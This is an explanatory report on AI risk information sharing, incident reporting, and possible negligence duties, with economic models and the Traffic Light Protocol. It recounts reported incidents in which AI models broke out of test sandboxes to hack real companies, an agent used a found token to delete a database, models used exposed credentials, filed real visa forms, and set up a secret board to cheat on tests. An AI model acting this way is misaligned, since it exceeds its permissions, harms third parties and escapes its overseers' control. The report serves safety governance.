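# Sharing Information About AI Risks: Best Practices and Whether They May Become Legal Duties

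## What is shared, who shares it, and what a legal duty is

Information sharing about AI risks means that AI developers, their customers, researchers and governments tell one another what they have learned about how AI systems fail and how people misuse them. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had channels for sharing such information, some of them compulsory, but the channels in AI are new. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits, while governments demand change. It is an open legal question whether a company that withholds a warning, or ignores one from others, may have to pay for the harm that follows.

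Sharing matters because nobody sees the whole of what goes wrong. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, watches its models in tests. Another firm often builds the product, and the hospital or bank that buys the product sees what happens in daily use. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and expect knowledge of AI failures to lie scattered along this chain. They cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If users of AI behave like those consumers, the company that trained the model will often hear late or not at all. Nor is it settled who should do what: NIST's *Workshop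 on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US standards institute, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the current US administration's term for advanced AI.)

An intrusion in July 2026 shows how information about an AI incident can be split between the victim, which has traces of the attack, and the developer, which knows its cause. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) had broken into its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack in some detail on July 16, but the company did not know whose model had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of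 Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had been taking a hacking test in an isolated environment when they found a way onto the internet and went to Hugging Face to steal the answers.

### The things worth sharing

An **AI incident** is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It did not ask for help. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the company's live database along with the backups, by the founder's account in eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. The outage lasted 30 hours. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026),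 an entry in the incident monitor of that intergovernmental organisation, classes the event as an incident because the harm had actually happened. (An AI system wrote the classification.)

A **near miss** is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

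Official definitions differ on this point. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, though they add that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses a separate term, "hazard", for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint US guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, uses the term "control incident". It applies when an agent, without instructions to do so from its operator or an attacker, does something significant that undermines the operator's limits on its task or on its freedom from human oversight. According to Hoefer, this counts whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected, and an event that only created a foreseeable or imminent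 risk of a control incident is a control near-miss. The 20 visa applications are therefore a near miss if judged by harm, probably a hazard under the OECD's definition, and, in Hoefer's view, much like a full control incident under the federal guidance. What companies must report under a law on "incidents" depends on how that law defines the word.

A **flaw** is a lasting condition, whereas an incident is an event. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A familiar example is a jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request that gets a model past its safeguards. A flaw may be present in a product for months before it causes an incident. Some flaws also affect many companies' models. Companies that receive flaw reports do not pass them on by default,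 so the finder has to write to every affected company separately.

**Threat information** covers who is attacking or misusing AI systems, how they generally do it, and what traces they leave. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI tools to extract indicators of compromise from a log of more than 17,000 events. These are traces that another company can use to recognise the same intruder on its own network.

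Finally, a **dangerous capability** is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI noted that the UK AI Security Institute had found models increasingly able to sustain long, many-step cyber operations in tests, and said the intrusion was a sign that this ability carries over to real systems. Such a finding can be worth sharing before anyone has been hurt or anything has malfunctioned, because a rival's next model may well have the same capability.

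### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose member firms have agreed to share some safety information with one another. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) uses four dimensions to distinguish the three terms in its title, which people use interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
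|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | At once, when someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Back and forth among the participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, which receive the notices | Internal teams and affected parties |

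Hugging Face did all three within days. It closed the hole and rebuilt the compromised machines, notified law enforcement, and published what it had learned for others to use.

The brief argues for keeping sharing and reporting separate because companies have different motives for each. Sharing depends on trust, and companies will share less if they expect it to lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost advantage. Reporting is generally required by a law, regulation, order or agreement, and it needs a precise threshold because a vague one produces so many notices that serious ones get missed. The Forum would therefore leave near misses and weaker signals mostly to voluntary channels. Its members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which would have to file reports, so it can be expected to prefer narrow thresholds. But Wei and Heim also found, in their review of other industries, that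 mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm and near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. They were describing existing practice and do not rule out compulsory near-miss reporting.

In practice the columns overlap, because a notice to an authority can be voluntary. The federal guidance of October 2026 is voluntary, yet one of its ten practices is to notify the government. Hoefer notes that the guidance opens channels to the three agencies for near misses as well as incidents.

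A大 duty to report "within a set period" can also allow long delays, because a company has to notice an incident before it can report it. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and the department heard about it in early October, according to Hoefer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports a similar lag at OpenAI, which took months to discover or disclose two incidents that it rated critical. Most of the delay in the Philadelphia case came before anyone at the company knew, so a reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have shortened only the time between late September and early October.

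### How a practice becomes a duty

Good practice is not legally binding in itself, but a statute or a contract can make it so. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, contains a duty to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. A customer can also make reporting a condition of doing business, though a contract normally binds only the parties to it. White House memoranda of 2024, which Wei and Heim cite, required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies.

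The remaining way is the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. It is part of tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation. Each US state has its own version. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) stresses how broad negligence law is. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, and a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty applies even without a contract or a statute that mentions AI.

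Someone who sues in negligence has to establish four elements:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed a duty of care to the person harmed.
- **Breach.** The defendant failed to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonable company would take in the circumstances.
- **Causation.** That failure brought about the harm.
- **Harm.** The claimant suffered an injury of a kind the law compensates. Bodily injury and damage to property plainly qualify; for some other kinds of loss the law is more grudging.

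If any one of them is missing, the claim fails.

Courts can consider both statutes and voluntary practice when deciding whether a company breached its duty of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that if a company broke a statute that protects people against the harm it caused, courts often treat this as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. They write that courts also give considerable weight to a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards and customs. Sharing could therefore become a legal expectation without legislation, if enough firms did it and a court counted a firm's failure to share against it. How far courts would apply this reasoning to AI is uncertain. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, there was little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose frontier models.

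### Firm A, firm B and a hospital

A hypothetical case illustrates the legal problem. In March, firm A finds that when something blocks its AI agents, they use login details that people have left in files the agents can read. Firm A fixes its own product and tells no one. In May, an agent sold by firm B does the same thing inside a hospital and shuts down the scheduling system, and the hospital loses $40 million.

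This scenario is realistic. The PocketOS agent did much the same with the token it found. When OpenAI reviewed its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face intrusion, it found a few cases in which they had used publicly exposed login details to get into accounts on other services. Competitors also run into related problems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both gained unauthorised access during testing, though by different routes. In the terms set out above, firm A found a flaw in March and the hospital suffered an incident in May. Firm A's discovery is the kind of early signal that the Frontier Model Forum would leave firms to share voluntarily.

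The case raises two questions. Should B have known? And should A have told?

B sold the agent that did the damage, so a court should readily see the hospital as someone B's activities put at risk. The argument will be about breach, particularly what information was available to B. A's silence helps B, because B cannot have overlooked a warning that nobody gave. The hospital would have to point to other sources, such as published accounts of similar failures elsewhere. A knew of the risk, but it neither made nor sold the hospital's agent, and the general duty as van der Merwe and colleagues state it concerns the risks of a company's *own* activities.

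The argument that negligence law nevertheless requires sharing can be stated in six premises. "Sharing" here covers both passing on warnings and paying attention to others' warnings.

Premise 1: Sharing information about incidents, threats and flaws reduces the risk of harm from AI systems.

Premise 2: Sharing costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

Premise 3: Careful firms do it.

Premise 4: Courts look to what careful firms do when they decide what reasonable care requires.

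Premise 5: The duty of care reaches the people harmed, in this case the hospital.

Premise 6: Sharing would have prevented the harm.

Conclusion: A firm that did not share is liable for the harm.

Premises 1 and 6 require different evidence. A practice that prevents one incident in ten is well worth having, but that rate would not win the hospital's case, because the hospital must show that a warning would probably have prevented its own shutdown. To do so, it must show that B's engineers would probably have read A's warning, believed it, and changed the product before May. The burden in Premise 2 is greater than the effort of writing an email. Hoefer observes that a candid account of what failed, and of when the company knew, could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to the engineers trying to prevent a repeat. Premise 3 concerns what firms actually do, and a handful of large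 developers exchanging warnings among themselves may not amount to an industry custom. The difference between A and B is greatest for Premise 5. It is fairly easy to grant that premise for B, which sold the hospital its agent, but much harder for A, a competitor that never dealt with the hospital.

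## How sharing could reduce risk, and how strong the evidence is

Premise 1 was that sharing reduces the risk of harm from AI systems. Most people who write about AI governance favour some form of incident reporting, but no study seems to have measured its effect on AI accidents. The closest measured outcome comes from data-breach law. The other evidence consists of economic models, figures from hospitals and aviation, and companies' own accounts of what happened in the summer of 2026. Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, and they acknowledge that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

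### Earlier warning

If companies build similar systems in similar ways, a failure at one suggests that the others may have the same problem. The best AI example so far began on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It halted all such tests on the first day, and by the second day it had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusions.

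This account comes from Anthropic, which was itself involved, though it had little to gain from inventing break-ins by its own models. The warning came too late to prevent the three incidents, but it led Anthropic to discover them, stop the tests and tell the victims. Nobody knows when the company would have checked without the warning.

The causes were also different. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability, whereas Anthropic's models had used an open connection that a contractor's test environment was not supposed to have. Patching OpenAI's vulnerability would not have helped Anthropic. The news was useful because Anthropic's engineers learned what symptom to search for. Last Week in AI, a newsletter, counts four developers whose models reached the live internet during tests that July and August: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Moonshot AI.

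Models from the same company can fail in different ways. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model identified its target as real and carried on. The second inferred that its target might be real but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases, but they are a reason to doubt that one company's model will behave exactly as another company's warning describes.

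### What a first sighting is worth

A simple calculation shows how large the gain from early warning could be. Suppose six firms sell similar AI agents with the same flaw. At each firm, the flaw causes an accident once every ten months on average, at random and independently of the other firms, until the firm learns of the flaw and immediately fixes it. Without sharing, each firm learns of the flaw only through its own accident, after ten months on average, and all six eventually have one.

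When firms share information, all of them can learn from the first sighting at any one firm. The rates of independent random events add up, so six firms with 0.1 sightings a month each have 0.6 a month between them. The average wait for the first sighting is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 months. If the news travels instantly, only one of the six firms has an accident.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

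| Case | Average time until the other firms know | Firms that have the accident, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10 months, each from its own accident | 6 of 6 |
| Instant sharing, identical flaw, independent sightings | 1.7 months | 1 of 6 |
| Only three of the firms' systems have the flaw | 3.3 months | 1 of 3 |
| Half of each firm's sightings come from events that hit all six at once | 2.9 months | 1.7 of 6 |
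| Every sighting hits all six at once | 10 months | 6 of 6 |
| The news takes three months | 4.7 months | 2.3 of 6 |
| The news takes seven months | 8.7 months | 3.5 of 6 |

If an event hits every firm at once, such as an attacker trying the same trick on all six in one afternoon, there is nobody left to warn. If the news is delayed, each of the five other firms may run into the flaw on its own before the news arrives. For a delay of *d* months, the probability that a given firm does so is 1 − e^(−d/10), which is 26% for three months and 50% for seven.

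Seven months is plausible. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which a model had got into outside systems in January, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company did not discover it until August. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that models at OpenAI set up a secret message board and swapped ideas for cheating on their tests, and that staff did not notice for weeks. A fast channel between companies adds little if the first company to encounter a flaw takes half a year to notice it. In the hypothetical case, firm A did notice the flaw, and firm B would have had from March to May to receive A's warning and change its product.

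### Rare failures and near misses

A single company may see too few cases of a rare failure to know that it exists. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a laboratory with 10,000 comparable runs would have a 65% chance of seeing none, and might conclude that its tests were safe. Six such laboratories that pooled their records would have only an 8% chance of seeing none. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but four of Anthropic's six involved the same test and the same victim, so the figures overstate the benefit of pooling.

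Near misses would make up most of any such pool. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and less than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event, and evidence that reducing near misses can reduce harms. If that pattern holds, a reporting system that collects only reports of serious harm misses most of the chances to learn.

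Wei and Heim suggest that near misses may be similarly valuable in AI if incidents occur at rates proportionate to those in other industries. Nobody has established the ratio of near misses to harms for AI. The hospital study counted incidents that people had reported, and a nurse who nearly gives the wrong drug will often realise it, but an AI agent's near miss may leave only a line in a log that nobody reads. A near miss is also informative only if it shares a cause with the accidents one wants to prevent. We may learn very little about an agent that hunts for passwords from a thousand cases of agents misreading a form. Near misses probably outnumber harms in AI too, but there is no basis for assuming that the figure of 300 applies.

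Public databases do not fill the gap. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. In aviation, by contrast, pilots and other staff have sent over two million reports since 1975 to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Wei and Heim write that these reports revealed hazards that no other source had shown. This is good evidence that people use the system and find it useful, but it does not show a measured drop in crashes.

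### One repair for many customers

Sometimes several companies have the same problem because they share a supplier. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one contractor, Irregular. On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes the test's open internet connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces both companies' incidents to configuration errors.

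In such a case, a warning is most useful to the supplier, which can fix the fault for every customer at once. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. If someone had noticed the January break-in when it happened and told Irregular, the contractor could have checked its connections before the April tests. The same reasoning would apply to firms A and B if they had built their agents on the same developer's model.

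However, a misconfigured server is easy to repair. Wei and Heim point out that safety failures in AI models are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself than an ordinary security hole. A developer that learns its model tends to use passwords it happens to find may only be able to make this happen less often.

### What governments could do with the information

Governments can act on some warnings that companies cannot. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a report that a model has new biological or hacking capabilities, which national-security experts could use to propose further tests. They also argue that regulators without such information get caught off guard, as when early drafts of the EU's AI Act failed to address general-purpose models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) add that reports of harm after a model's release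 can show which problems existing regulators could handle and where the law has gaps. These arguments are sensible, but neither work measures how much safer such reporting makes the public.

The only measured outcome concerns data breaches. Kesari (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, found that when states required companies to report breaches to the state attorney general, consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

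This is useful evidence for compulsory reporting to an authority. It is much weaker evidence for voluntary sharing among firms, because the laws may have worked by deterring unsafe practices, as Wei and Heim suggest. A company that fears having to report a breach has a reason to prevent one, whether or not anybody learns from the reports. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of thefts.

### Why firms share too little

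The firm that gives a warning bears the expense and embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to its rivals. Each firm would therefore prefer to receive warnings without giving any. The embarrassment can be considerable. Last Week in AI reports that the Hugging Face incident led to a bill in Congress and a demand from 15 state attorneys general that OpenAI preserve its records.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, turned this free-rider problem into a mathematical model. Two firms each have one set of data to protect. Firm 1 loses a fixed sum L₁ if someone breaks in, and a break-in at firm 2 neither helps nor hurts it. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security. Firm 2 spends x₂ and passes on a fraction θ₂ of the resulting knowledge, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The probability of a break-in at firm 1, written P₁, falls as x₁ and θ₂x₂ rise,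 though each further dollar helps less than the one before. Firm 1 chooses x₁ to minimise its expected cost:

P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

Firm 2 faces the same problem with the numbers reversed. Gordon and colleagues also assume that knowledge from one firm never makes the other firm's own spending more productive.

Suppose first that an outside body sets how much the firms share and can enforce this at no cost. Sharing then lowers each firm's expected costs, but it also lets the firms spend less on security. In the simplest version of the model, each dollar's worth of knowledge a firm receives replaces a dollar of its own spending. If each firm would spend $100 alone and each shares half of what it knows, each cuts its spending to about $67, receives knowledge worth about $33, and is exactly as secure as before. Under other assumptions, security can improve or get worse. In one example, the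 probability of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194% because the firm saves more on security than it expects to lose from extra break-ins.

This result is a problem for Premise 1. The firms are better off in every version of the model, but the model does not count losses to outsiders. A hospital that relies on the firms' products gains nothing if the firms use shared knowledge to cut their budgets.

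If the firms decide for themselves how much to share, they share nothing. The information firm 1 gives away does not protect firm 1, and it allows firm 2 to spend less, which leaves firm 2 with less knowledge to give back. Gordon and colleagues conclude that a sharing agreement will collapse without some additional incentive. One remedy they examine is to charge each firm for the other's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. They assume that everybody knows each firm's potential losses and its chances of a break-in, which is hardly true in practice. Making firm A pay for the hospital's $40 million loss would be a cruder way to create the same incentive.

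Companies do publish warnings, so the prediction of zero sharing is too strong. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result by including customers. In its model, two competitors choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set prices. Better security attracts buyers and softens price competition, so when one firm shares or invests more, the other does too. The benefit of sharing is greater when the firms are larger and their products are more similar.

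Frontier AI looks like a market where this could work, because a few large companies sell similar products. But Wei and Heim expect that competition may inhibit voluntary reporting. Neither view has been tested in AI. In both models, though, firms left alone share less than would be best for society.

Experience in other industries suggests that even a well-designed sharing system may attract few participants. The US railway regulator copied the aviation system, including having NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. The US government's automated exchange of cyber-threat indicators has also struggled to keep its contributors. Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule for AI, under which only developers that contribute information receive any from the others. This would prevent free riding, but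 a firm could still contribute trivial information, and the rule might exclude the firm that most needs a warning.

### What can go wrong

A company can also share too much. When Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, the first automated pass flagged 9.2 million for a closer look by Claude. Anthropic confirmed four incidents, one for every 2.3 million flags. A company that forwarded all its raw alerts would overwhelm the recipients. False alarms can also disrupt testing. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests within a day of starting its search, which was sensible given what it found, but a company that did this after every rumour would get little testing done.

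Other warnings are correct but lead to no change. The Next Web notes that almost no other developer could have run a search on Anthropic's scale, so a small firm that heard OpenAI's news might have had no practical way to act on it. Even Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. Wei and Heim describe reporting as only the first step towards learning, to be followed by investigation and changes to the system. They note that AI still lacks agreed methods for investigating incidents.

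Finally, details can reach the wrong people. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how a hacker intercepted documents from CERT, a US centre that collected reports of software flaws, and posted the specifics of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. Another company accused CERT of passing the company's findings to third parties and cut ties with it. The danger may last longer in AI, because a trick that works on a model can keep working after the developer learns of it. But a warning does not always need the dangerous details. Firm A could have written that blocked agents sometimes use login details left in files, which would have been enough for firm B to test its own product.

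## What good sharing practice consists of

If firm A had sent only a one-sentence warning, firm B would still not have known how often the behaviour occurs, whether it could pass the warning to the hospital, or whom to ask for more information. A careful sender settles these points in advance. "Best practice" here means sensible choices about what to share, what to remove, who should receive the information, how far recipients may pass it on, what they may use it for, when to send it, and how to learn whether it helped.

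Most of the written advice on sharing comes from cybersecurity. The most complete is *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), which NIST published mainly for US federal agencies. It advises organisations to agree on sharing rules before an incident, because people have no time to negotiate during one. This advice is based on practitioners' experience and illustrative scenarios, not on trials that compare one kind of warning with another.

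### What is worth sharing

A warning is worth sending if the recipient would act differently after reading it. Johnson and colleagues want an indicator, meaning a technical trace of an attack, to be timely, relevant to the recipient's systems, accurate, specific enough to limit false alarms, and complete enough to act on. They distinguish indicators, such as the internet address of an attacker's server, from descriptions of how an attacker behaves. An address is useful when one intruder attacks many companies from the same server. An address would not help firm B, because firm A's problem did not involve an intruder. Firm B needs to know what the agent did and under what conditions.

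Deciding how serious a problem must be to deserve a warning is harder. A low threshold catches early signs, but it also produces what the Frontier Model Forum calls "low-value noise", which is information that arrives without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. Wei and Heim found that national and international systems in other industries concentrate on incidents that are severe, that predict worse ones, or that a whole industry can learn from. Local systems and companies' own complaint channels can accept smaller matters. A's discovery hurt nobody, but it belongs in the wider channel because many companies sell agents that can read their customers' files.

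Senders also need a common way of describing what happened. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, launched a scheme for sharing AI incidents in October 2024. MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) explains that a useful record covers the affected AI components, the affected system and users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The record uses STIX, an existing format that lets security software read threat information automatically. The scheme covers accidents as well as attacks (MITRE, 2024), but firm A would have to leave the section on the attacker blank. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend extending formats like STIX to cover failures specific to AI rather than inventing a separate vocabulary. This is sensible, since companies have already bought tools that read the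 existing formats.

### What to remove first

Reports of attacks should generally keep what identifies the attacker and remove what identifies the victim. Johnson and colleagues would share the address of the attacker's server but disguise the addresses of the company's own machines. They would also delete personal data that recipients do not need, preferably with software, because people are slow and make mistakes. A machine that appears forty times in a log needs the same made-up name each time, or the reader cannot follow what happened. Likewise, "file 3" in an agent's log should remain "file 3" throughout.

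Trade secrets raise a further problem when the recipient is a competitor. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) considers what developers should disclose before they train a model, but its legal point also applies here. Competition authorities sometimes treat release dates and cost structures as sensitive, so a private exchange of such facts between rivals may raise competition concerns. Rivals can reduce these concerns by going through a third party or a government, or by sharing only what is necessary. For example, a warning about stray passwords does not need to include a launch date or a price.

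Details that would let a reader repeat an attack are the hardest to handle, because defenders often need them to reproduce the fault. MITRE (2025) planned to produce vulnerability reports that others can verify and reproduce. One compromise is the tear-line report, in which the sender puts the more sensitive material in a separate part that only some recipients receive. Some evidence should not be shared at all. Longpre and colleagues point out that if a model produces sexual images of children, possessing or submitting the images may be a crime. Their reporting form asks about this at the start and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

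People sharing information can also remove too much of it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (such as through a website or inside another company's product), and the user's location, which can affect which laws apply. Most of the 12 reporting systems the researchers surveyed had a set question for only one of these details, the model's name.

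### Who receives it

Security researchers have long used **coordinated vulnerability disclosure**, in which the finder tells the software's maker first, gives it enough time to fix the problem, and only then tells the public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes the same for flaws in AI models, with a public catalogue modelled on MITRE's catalogue of vulnerabilities. The paper describes a case that existing arrangements only partly covered. The company Skylight Cyber found a weakness in a malware detector made by Cylance. CERT, the US coordination centre for software flaws, published a note on the weakness, but it never received an entry in MITRE's catalogue.

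Two features of AI complicate the idea. The first is that a flaw may affect many developers at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that attach tags to each flaw report. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about anything that affects cybersecurity. Longpre and colleagues have built a form that sends one report to as many developers, agencies and databases as the reporter chooses. It has six compulsory fields, whereas MITRE's form has 15 compulsory fields and 53 in total. They have not yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

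The other complication is that a developer may only be able to make a flaw occur less often. Someone who finds a flaw and waits for a complete repair before telling the public could wait forever. For AI flaws, it therefore makes more sense to set a publication date at the start and move it only for a stated reason.

The sender must also choose a channel, and channels differ in more than their membership. Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions. The last column of the table shows how they apply to firm A's warning.

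| Dimension | Options | Firm A's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | From one company to others, directly or through a coordinator |
| Type of incident | Safety, security, rights | Safety, with consequences for security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | A hazard if A saw it only in tests |
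| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous | Open or confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing, then public disclosure |

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because fear of fines discourages sharing, and Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each. This gives A a reason to send its warning to an industry body or a coordinator that cannot punish it.

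Anonymity encourages companies to come forward, but Johnson and colleagues note that recipients trust an unsigned warning less and cannot tell whether two such warnings come from two sources or one. Recipients also cannot easily ask the sender questions. A confidential channel, in which the coordinator knows the sender and the recipients do not, avoids most of these problems. In frontier AI, though, it may do little to hide the sender's identity, because there are so few developers that a description of the product can reveal who made it.

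No single body yet does all this for AI. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts to help rank priorities for AI security, and sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Their main proposal is an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, a member body like those that banks and hospitals already use to exchange security warnings. Failing that, they suggest smaller projects, including a common classification of incidents, standard forms for near misses, and ways to share details without exposing a company's secrets. Three of the authors work for Irregular, the contractor that built the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents. They disclose that several of the agenda's recommendations could bring the company business, and their examples include red-teaming and auditing but not sharing.

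A member body also has to decide whom to admit. MITRE gives companies access to its anonymised incident data if they submit their own incidents, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024). Like the similar reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues propose, this could shut out a small hospital with nothing to submit.

### The Traffic Light Protocol, and what recipients may do

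Recipients of a warning need to know how widely they may share it. Cybersecurity uses four colour-coded labels for this, set out in the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

| Label | Who may see the information | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people in a meeting | Nobody else could act on it without serious risk to someone's privacy, reputation or operations |
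| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know | Others have to help, but wider circulation is risky |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, though not through public channels | It would make the wider community more alert |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

A sender who wants to keep an amber warning inside the recipient's organisation labels it TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Anyone who wants to share a warning more widely than its label allows must ask the sender.

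The labels come from cybersecurity, and their definitions can cause trouble in AI. FIRST defines "clients" as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation. The hospital buys an AI agent from firm B, not cybersecurity services, so B could reasonably doubt whether an amber label lets it warn the hospital. (The older version that Johnson and colleagues reprint refers to "clients or customers", which would have covered the hospital.) If the sender of a green warning does not define the community, recipients are to assume that it means the cybersecurity and defence community. An AI company should therefore write down whom it means by "clients" and "community".

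The labels are not a formal classification scheme. FIRST does not intend them to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a company that sends an amber notice to a public body cannot count on the label to keep the notice secret.

A label also doesn't settle what recipients may *use* the information for. B might quote A's warning in a sales pitch, or use a collection of jailbreaks in ordinary product development. The Frontier Model Forum lets its members use what they receive only to make AI safer and more secure. Such a restriction makes senders more willing to be candid, but it must still let B test its product, change it and warn its customers. Labels can't give the sender legal protection either.

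### When to send it, and how to learn whether it helped

Speed conflicts with accuracy. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if the deadline assumes that the investigation is finished. Gekker and colleagues put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness, partly because AI products change so quickly that a warning can be out of date within months. Sending two notices can meet both concerns. For compulsory reports of severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that the company report soon after discovering the incident and add its findings later.

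A voluntary warning can work the same way, with a first notice that describes what the company saw and what others should check, and a second that explains the cause. The sender should say plainly what it does not yet know. Some statutes set deadlines, but a voluntary sender has to judge how long it can wait, based on how severe the threat is and how fast it can spread. In the earlier calculation with six firms, a three-month delay raised the average number of accidents from 1 to 2.3, so waiting that long for a perfect explanation would be hard to justify.

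The sender then needs to hear back from recipients. Johnson and colleagues recommend that recipients be able to report errors, suggest improvements and ask for more information, and that the sender be able to correct or withdraw a warning. In one of their scenarios, a government team passes traces of an attack to companies in the aviation industry. Some of the companies detect the same attacker, find new traces and send these to the team. The team removes the companies' names before passing the new traces on.

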